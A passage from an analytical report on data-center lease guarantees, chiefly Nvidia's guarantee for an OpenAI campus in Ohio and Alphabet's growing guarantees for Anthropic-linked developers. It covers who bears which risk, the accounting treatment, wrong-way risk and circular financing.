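- It can require the landlord to look for a new tenant.
- It can have the landlord put the property up for sale.
- It can let the lease end.
- It can postpone the choice for up to a year while paying certain costs.

Google can also postpone its decision at Lake Mariner, but its contract sets no limit on the delay. Nvidia's one-year limit gives SB Energy's lenders more certainty about when they will know the outcome.

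If Nvidia does not take over the lease, it may owe a "Covered Loss Amount". The formula is not public, but the form refers to a guaranteed minimum value for each phase and to the proceeds of a sale. If the formula works like an ordinary residual value guarantee, Nvidia would owe about $3 billion on a phase with a guaranteed minimum of $10 billion that the landlord sold for $7 billion, net of costs.

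According to Dina, SB Energy must first try to find a new tenant at the same price, then try to sell, and only then ask Nvidia for the shortfall. The form seems to give Nvidia more choice, although the unpublished terms for each option could require that order.

Dina also says that the guarantee covers the buildings' value and not OpenAI's rent. That is broadly right about the main payment, but Nvidia says in its accounts that the guarantee covers "defined portions of lease and power payments". Under the form, Nvidia can owe some of these running costs after a default, once the landlord has used up the tenant's security deposit and any reserve for debt payments.

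Nvidia has several ways to limit its loss. The landlord must pursue the tenant's parent company, which has guaranteed the lease, and collect any insurance for lost rent. Whatever the landlord recovers reduces Nvidia's maximum payment. OpenAI has also agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays, though that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

Nvidia's guarantee ends early if OpenAI reaches a certain credit rating, which Nvidia has not published, or provides a suitable replacement, such as a bank's letter of credit. Google's guarantee in Kentucky also ends when the tenant's credit is strong enough.

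#### What Nvidia gets in return

The campus must use Nvidia's technology exclusively, with limited exceptions, for at least 20 years from the start of each lease. The contract does not tie this minimum to OpenAI's rating, so the exclusivity may well last longer than the guarantee.

Volta is spending about $3.7 billion on Nvidia chips for its 121 MW campus in Norway. At that price per megawatt, filling 4.25 gigawatts of data-center capacity would cost about $130 billion. Nvidia's gross profit was 75% of revenue in the quarter ended July 2026, so it might earn about $97 billion from those sales before research and other operating expenses. OpenAI would probably replace the chips several times over 20 years.

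The guarantee did not produce all of those sales, because OpenAI would have bought many Nvidia chips anyway. But the guarantee seems to have been essential to this campus. According to the form, the landlord agreed to sign the lease "if and only if" Nvidia gave the guarantee.

Nvidia also avoids financing the construction itself. According to Fortune (2026), SEC staff concluded in July 2026 that some data-center debt falls outside rules that require sponsors to keep part of the risk, which makes it easier for Nvidia to bring in outside money.

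### Chip makers and companies that need data centers

Nvidia and AMD give guarantees mainly so that customers can buy their chips. Meta gave one to secure data centers for its own use without committing to them for decades. The table compares the main terms, with a dash where a detail is missing.

| Guarantor and project | Promise made to | Maximum | Length | What sets it off | What the guarantor gains |
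|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, CoreWeave | CoreWeave | $6.3 billion | Until April 2032 | CoreWeave has unsold capacity | Chip sales and use of the capacity |
| Nvidia, AI cloud agreements (may include CoreWeave) | Neoclouds | $36 billion in July 2026 | Into fiscal 2032 or later | Other customers do not take the capacity | Chip sales and sometimes a share of revenue |
| Nvidia, neoclouds' leases | Landlords | $3.5 billion in July 2026 | 5–7 years | A neocloud defaults | Probably chip sales |
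| Nvidia, PORTS-Pike | SB Energy's subsidiaries | $105 billion | Up to 20 years for each phase | OpenAI stops paying or becomes insolvent | Exclusive use of its technology on the campus |
| Meta, Hyperion | Joint venture with Blue Owl | Capped, amount not announced | First 16 years | Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much value | Short leases |
| AMD, Crusoe (reported) | Crusoe | — | — | Crusoe cannot find customers for the chips | Chip sales |

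A chip maker may have little use for the data centers it guarantees. Nvidia rents computing capacity for its own research and, as of July 2026, had committed $29 billion to cloud services for that purpose. It could probably use a neocloud's spare computers or even a small data center, but it is much less likely to need 4.25 gigawatts of capacity in Ohio. So if OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would probably look for another tenant.

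Google has reasons of both kinds, because it designs chips that Anthropic buys and runs a large cloud business that could use a building or rent out the computers in it. The cloud business makes Google a more natural replacement tenant than Nvidia, and Google's contracts at Lake Mariner in many cases require it to become the tenant if Fluidstack defaults.

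## Who bears which risk, and how much has moved to Google

Google's guarantees shift one large risk to Google, the risk that a tenant stops paying, and generally only after the building opens. Developers and their lenders keep most of the other risks. The table describes a typical project with a Google guarantee. Where it lists both the developer and its lenders, the developer loses money first, and the lenders lose money only if the project's income and assets can't cover the debt.

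| Risk | Before handover | While Google's guarantee is in force | After the guarantee ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Developer and lenders | Developer and lenders, for defects and any unfinished buildings | Developer and lenders, for defects |
| Power supply | Developer and lenders | Developer and lenders, if an outage reduces the rent | Developer and lenders |
| Tenant default | Developer and lenders | Google up to its limit, then developer and lenders | Developer and lenders |
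| Re-letting | Developer and lenders | Google if it takes over the lease; mainly developer and lenders if it pays a fee | Developer and lenders |
| Refinancing | Developer and lenders | Developer and lenders, though the guarantee helps them | Developer and lenders |
| Obsolete buildings | Developer and lenders | Tenant, or Google if it takes over the lease | Tenant until its lease ends, then developer and any remaining lenders |

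### Construction and power

No developer has announced a Google guarantee that pays for a late or unfinished building. In Kentucky, as Moadel notes, this risk stays with TeraWulf and its lenders. Delays are expensive because interest is due even when no rent is coming in. If the whole Kentucky campus opened six months late, TeraWulf would wait for about $475 million of rent and, at 8%, owe $210 million of interest in the meantime.

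Turnkey contractors may absorb part of the risk of cost overruns at River Bend and in Kentucky. At Lake Mariner, the parent company, TeraWulf, promised to cover overruns, which helps the bondholders but leaves TeraWulf's shareholders to bear the cost.

The tenant bears most of the risk of electricity prices, at least at Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack pays for all the power it uses. The developer has to make sure there is enough power. TeraWulf listed the availability and cost of power and electrical equipment among the risks to its business when it announced Google's first guarantee. If a grid connection is late, the building can't open and Google's guarantee can't start. If the power fails later, the tenant may owe less rent, and Google guarantees only what the tenant owes.

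Google would go a little further in the Nexus project in Texas, where it was expected to guarantee Anthropic's payments for electricity as well as rent. Someone else would still be responsible for making sure the power plant works.

### Tenant default and empty buildings

Google's share of the default risk varies by site. It guarantees all the rent at River Bend, a little under half at Lake Mariner and Barber Lake, and about 14% at Abernathy. The guarantees have remaining terms of up to 15 years, according to the company's report for the quarter ended June 30 (Alphabet, 2026). The Abernathy lease lasts 25 years, so Google's support there should end roughly ten years or more before Fluidstack's obligations do.

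After a default, someone also has to find a use for the building. Suppose Google took over all three Fluidstack leases at Lake Mariner and could sublet the space only for 30% less than the old rent. Google would lose about $200 million a year, and TeraWulf's lenders would lose nothing. If Google paid the termination fees instead, the lenders would get much of their money back early, but TeraWulf would have to find a tenant in the same weak market. Google would share that problem through its new stake in TeraWulf.

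### Refinancing and obsolete buildings

Google has not promised to repay or refinance any developer's bonds when they mature. This matters most for the five-year bonds, which mature long before rent could repay them. A guarantee still in force should make new lenders more willing to refinance those bonds. Lake Mariner will have that advantage, but Kentucky probably won't. Hut 8's notes for River Bend largely avoid the problem because they have a longer term.

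Obsolescence affects the chips first, but the developers don't own them. Separate financing pays for the chips, 张 reports, and Broadcom, which helps design them, has given its own guarantees in many of those deals. Buildings age more slowly, though later chips may need more power or different cooling. The tenant must keep paying for an outdated building until its lease ends, so the developer bears this risk mainly after the lease, which could end as early as July 2036 at CB-3 in Lake Mariner.

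Google has promised only to meet a tenant's obligations, whereas Nvidia in Ohio and Meta at Hyperion have guaranteed something closer to the value of the buildings. Google could still end up paying rent on an outdated building if it took over the lease, or owning part of one if it paid the fee.

### How much Alphabet has promised

The table below shows how Alphabet's promises grew in 2026. The year-end figure for power equipment comes from *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its 2025 annual report. A dash marks a figure missing from the comparison.

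| | End of 2025 | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data-center guarantees | $16.9 billion | $43.8 billion | $48.0 billion |
| Data-center guarantees promised but not signed | — | — | $27.7 billion |
| Guarantees for power equipment | $5.7 billion | $7.6 billion | $22.8 billion |
| Liability recorded for the signed data-center guarantees | $69 million | $815 million | — |
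| Alphabet's own leases that have not begun | — | $85.2 billion | $130.5 billion |

Signed data-center guarantees grew by $26.8 billion in the first half of 2026 but by only $4.2 billion in the third quarter. The slowdown may be temporary, because Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion in guarantees that it had not yet signed. Of that, $10.0 billion is for Crux AI, Alphabet's venture with Blackstone, and $17.7 billion is for other projects, which may include Hawesville.

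The guarantees for power equipment tripled in three months. They help other companies order equipment with long delivery times for Alphabet's own future energy supply, so they do not protect developers such as TeraWulf from a late grid connection. If Alphabet has to pay under a guarantee, it may receive certain assets in return. The guarantees outstanding in June were due to expire by the end of September, so most of the $22.8 billion must be new or renewed.

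Together, these promises total $98.5 billion, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is the most Alphabet could have to pay, and much of it covers unfinished buildings. At TeraWulf's sites, only the guarantee for CB-3 was in force by early November. That guarantee is for $600 million, little more than 1% of the signed total.

### How Alphabet records the guarantees

Wallstreetcn's *Google's Off-Balance Sheet Guarantees Surge Sixfold in Nine Months to $43.8 Billion* (2026) describes the guarantees as off-balance-sheet, which is mostly right. Under US accounting rules, Alphabet treats them as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else meets its obligations. The balance sheet includes only their fair value, roughly what Alphabet would have to pay another company to take them over. The maximum Alphabet could have to pay under the guarantees,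 called the notional amount, appears in the notes to the accounts.

Alphabet values these guarantees with a model that weights possible outcomes by their probability, because they have no market price. The inputs include default rates, interest rates and Alphabet's rights under the contracts. Alphabet does not reduce the notional amount for any cash or shares it might receive after paying a termination fee, so its loss could be smaller than that amount even if it paid the maximum.

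Alphabet's recorded liability rose from 0.4% of the notional amount at the end of 2025 to 1.9% by June, so its estimate of the cost per dollar guaranteed more than quadrupled. Alphabet did not explain the change. The newer guarantees may last longer or cover weaker tenants, or Alphabet may think defaults have become more likely.

Little of the growth in Alphabet's guarantee liability has reduced its profit. The liability grew by $746 million in six months, but Alphabet reported a loss of only $77 million on the guarantees. The other $669 million or so was probably the value of new guarantees when Alphabet signed them, which it would have offset in its accounts with fees, warrants or other benefits. If defaults later became more likely, the increase in the liability would directly reduce profit.

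Alphabet also leaves many of the guaranteed data-center companies out of its consolidated accounts. It classes them as "variable interest entities", companies that another company might control or support without owning most of the shares. Alphabet would have to consolidate such a company if it directed the activities that most affected the company's results. It has concluded that it does not direct those activities, so it does not count these companies' bonds as its own debt. But if Google took over a lease after a default, it would generally have to record the future rent as a liability.

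### The guarantees compared with Alphabet's cash and debt

In the 12 months to September 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in about $180 billion of cash, and it spent about $160 billion on property and equipment. That left $19.7 billion of free cash flow, 73% less than a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in, and it planned to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth.

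Alphabet could pay all $48.0 billion of signed guarantees with a little over three months of operating cash flow. It also had about $155 billion in cash and debt securities at the end of June. But it has plans for most of its cash and has been raising more. In the third quarter, it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock.

The face value of Alphabet's long-term debt doubled from $49.1 billion at the end of 2025 to $101.1 billion in June. The new notes would bring it to about $130 billion, before any repayments. Counting the signed guarantees as debt would raise that total by 37%, and counting all $98.5 billion of promises would raise it by 76%.

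Rating agencies can adjust a company's debt for guarantees, but adding the full amount would assume that Alphabet will have to pay the maximum on every one. 张 reports that rating agencies and market analysts thought Alphabet's cash flow was strong enough to support the guarantees, and noted that the warrants it receives from developers offset some of the risk. Jordan Chalfin, head of technology research at the credit research firm CreditSights, was also unworried. These views date from the summer, before the power-equipment guarantees tripled.

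Alphabet's signed guarantees equal about 5% of its purchase commitments, which it owes whether or not any tenant defaults. Those commitments rose from $707.0 billion in June to $924.4 billion in September. In June, most were for long-term supplies of computing equipment and components.

### Google's other ties to Anthropic

Google was one of Anthropic's first investors, and it announced another $10 billion investment in 2026, according to 智通财经's *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026). At the end of June, Alphabet held $124.3 billion of shares in private companies that it does not significantly influence. Most of that was in one company, almost certainly Anthropic. Alphabet had also committed $20.0 billion of further funding to a private company, probably Anthropic again, if that company reaches certain operational and financial milestones by 2030.

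Changes in the value of such stakes can dominate Alphabet's results. Its second-quarter net income was $112.1 billion, as Fortune (2026) reports, but about $99 billion of its pretax profit came from gains on shares, mainly in SpaceX and Anthropic. In the third quarter, it lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026).

Anthropic is also a Google cloud customer and uses Google's AI chips. Google rents out the chips through its cloud and sells them as complete systems. A customer can't use chips without a building and electricity, so a guarantee that gets a building financed can lead to a chip sale. Google's inventory, mainly chip systems and consumer devices, grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Rijo notes that Alphabet's earnings release did not explain the increase.

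The accounting makes such sales attractive. When Google sells chip systems itself, it generally records the hardware revenue once the customer takes control of them. The guarantee on the building may last another 15 years, so Google would report the sale long before it knew whether the guarantee had cost it anything.

All this gives Google a strong reason to keep Anthropic in business, which should reassure lenders. But it also means that a guarantee isn't an independent judgment that the tenant is safe. Google might accept a risk that an ordinary guarantor would refuse, because it expects to earn more from the chips and the shares.

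### Wrong-way risk

A guarantee carries wrong-way risk if the guarantor is likely to have to pay just when it is under strain or when what it receives in return is worth least. Google's guarantees carry this risk because so many depend on Anthropic. 智通财经 reports that Lake Mariner, Abernathy, Barber Lake, River Bend and Sullivan County all supply Anthropic through Fluidstack. Google's guarantees supported about $35 billion of financing for those sites. That figure probably includes the chips, since the bonds for the buildings came to just over $15 billion. Hawesville has since increased Google's exposure to Anthropic, and the Nexus campus described in MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026) would increase it further.

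If only Fluidstack failed, Google would be in a fairly comfortable position, because Anthropic would still need the buildings. Google would be in a much worse position if Anthropic failed.

A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose Google has guaranteed ten leases for $4.8 billion each, or $48 billion in all, and each tenant has a 5% chance of defaulting. After a default, Google sublets the building for most of the old rent and loses 20% of the guaranteed amount. Its expected loss, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, is:

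10 leases × 5% × 20% × $4.8 billion = $0.48 billion

If the defaults are independent, there is a 60% chance that no tenant defaults and about a 0.1% chance that four or more do, so Google is almost certain to lose less than $3 billion.

Now suppose all ten tenants depend on the same AI company, so they default together or not at all. Each still has a 5% chance of defaulting, and the expected loss is still $0.48 billion. But Google now has a 5% chance of losing $9.6 billion.

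Rents would probably fall too, since ten large buildings would need new tenants at once, perhaps while other AI companies were cutting back. If Google lost 60% of each guaranteed amount instead of 20%, it would lose $28.8 billion, and the expected loss would triple.

| | Expected loss | Chance of any loss | Loss if all ten tenants default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent defaults, rents hold up | $0.48 billion | 40% | $9.6 billion, but almost impossible |
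| Tenants default together, rents hold up | $0.48 billion | 5% | $9.6 billion |
| Tenants default together, rents fall | $1.44 billion | 5% | $28.8 billion |

The first two rows have the same expected loss, which is why Alphabet's recorded liability doesn't fully measure its risk. An estimate based mainly on averages could be $815 million either because Alphabet expects a few small losses or because it sees a small chance of a very large one, and the accounts don't show which.

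If Anthropic failed, Google would suffer losses beyond the guarantees. Alphabet would have to write off most of its stake in Anthropic, which could cost more than all the signed guarantees. Its cloud business would lose a major customer, and the warrants it received from TeraWulf and Cipher would probably be worth much less. It would also be paying for its own new leases when it needed less space. The $20.0 billion funding commitment carries less of this risk, because Alphabet owes the money only if Anthropic does well.

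The third quarter of 2026 was a very mild version of this. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative, it lost money on its shareholdings, and its TeraWulf warrants lost about 40% of their value, all without a tenant defaulting. Still, much of the loss on shareholdings may have come from SpaceX, whose shares were already publicly traded. Heavy spending on Alphabet's own data centers explains most of the cash shortfall.

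Lenders are less exposed to wrong-way risk than Google is. A fall in rents would reduce the value of their buildings, but a guarantee in force would then be worth more to them, as long as Google could pay. It probably could, because even the $28.8 billion loss in the example is only about two months of Alphabet's operating cash flow.

### The case against circular financing

Financing is circular when a supplier gives its customer money or credit that helps the customer buy from the supplier. 智通财经 describes such ties as common in the AI industry, where large technology companies invest in, buy from and guarantee one another. Google has invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic uses Google's chips and cloud services. Google's guarantees help developers borrow to build the data centers that hold the chips. As Anthropic grows, Google's shares in it rise in value, and Google reports the gain as profit.

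Google owns a minority stake in Crux AI and has promised guarantees to support it. Rijo reports that Crux also has a $16.8 billion contract with Google, which Alphabet includes in its $567.7 billion backlog of future revenue. Some of the demand in that backlog therefore depends on Google's own support.

Critics worry that investors will mistake this kind of demand for independent evidence that customers want AI. They also worry about where the risk has gone, and Dina calls Google's guarantees the clearest measure yet of an AI build-out financed by moving risk off companies' books.

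Circular deals can be sound. Manufacturers have long helped customers pay for expensive equipment, and this works if the customers can earn enough from it. Anthropic's other sources of money include the $81 billion from its stock market listing, far more than the $10 billion Google said it would invest in 2026. That weakens the claim that Google is mostly paying itself, though Anthropic could raise less from shareholders in a falling market.

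The secrecy is harder to defend because outsiders can't match most of Alphabet's signed guarantees to a particular site, so they can't tell how much of the total depends on the same few companies. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 all depend partly on Anthropic, Fluidstack and Google, so an investor who owns bonds from all three might be less diversified than they think.

### Whether Google could absorb the losses

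The sums are small for Alphabet. Spread over 15 years, $48.0 billion averages $3.2 billion a year, less than 2% of Alphabet's operating cash flow in the 12 months to September 2026. Paid all at once, it would still be less than the $51.4 billion the company spent on property and equipment in the third quarter.

Google could also use the capacity. According to 智通财经, it has agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for computing power from October 2026 to June 2029, a total of about $30 billion. It might therefore welcome a finished data center with a power connection. Many of the guaranteed buildings will also contain chips Google designed and knows how to run, although it would need an agreement with whoever owned or had financed them.

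This is a good answer to the risk that Fluidstack fails, or that Anthropic loses its customers to competitors while demand for AI keeps growing. In the second case, Google might be one of the competitors that needed the space. It is a much weaker answer if demand falls across the industry, because Google would be taking over buildings while its own new leases were starting, and would have trouble subletting either.

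If Alphabet signs everything it had promised by September, its data-center guarantees will reach $75.7 billion, about four and a half times the total at the end of 2025. It could probably still afford that, but its cash flow offers less reassurance when it is spending more cash than it generates.
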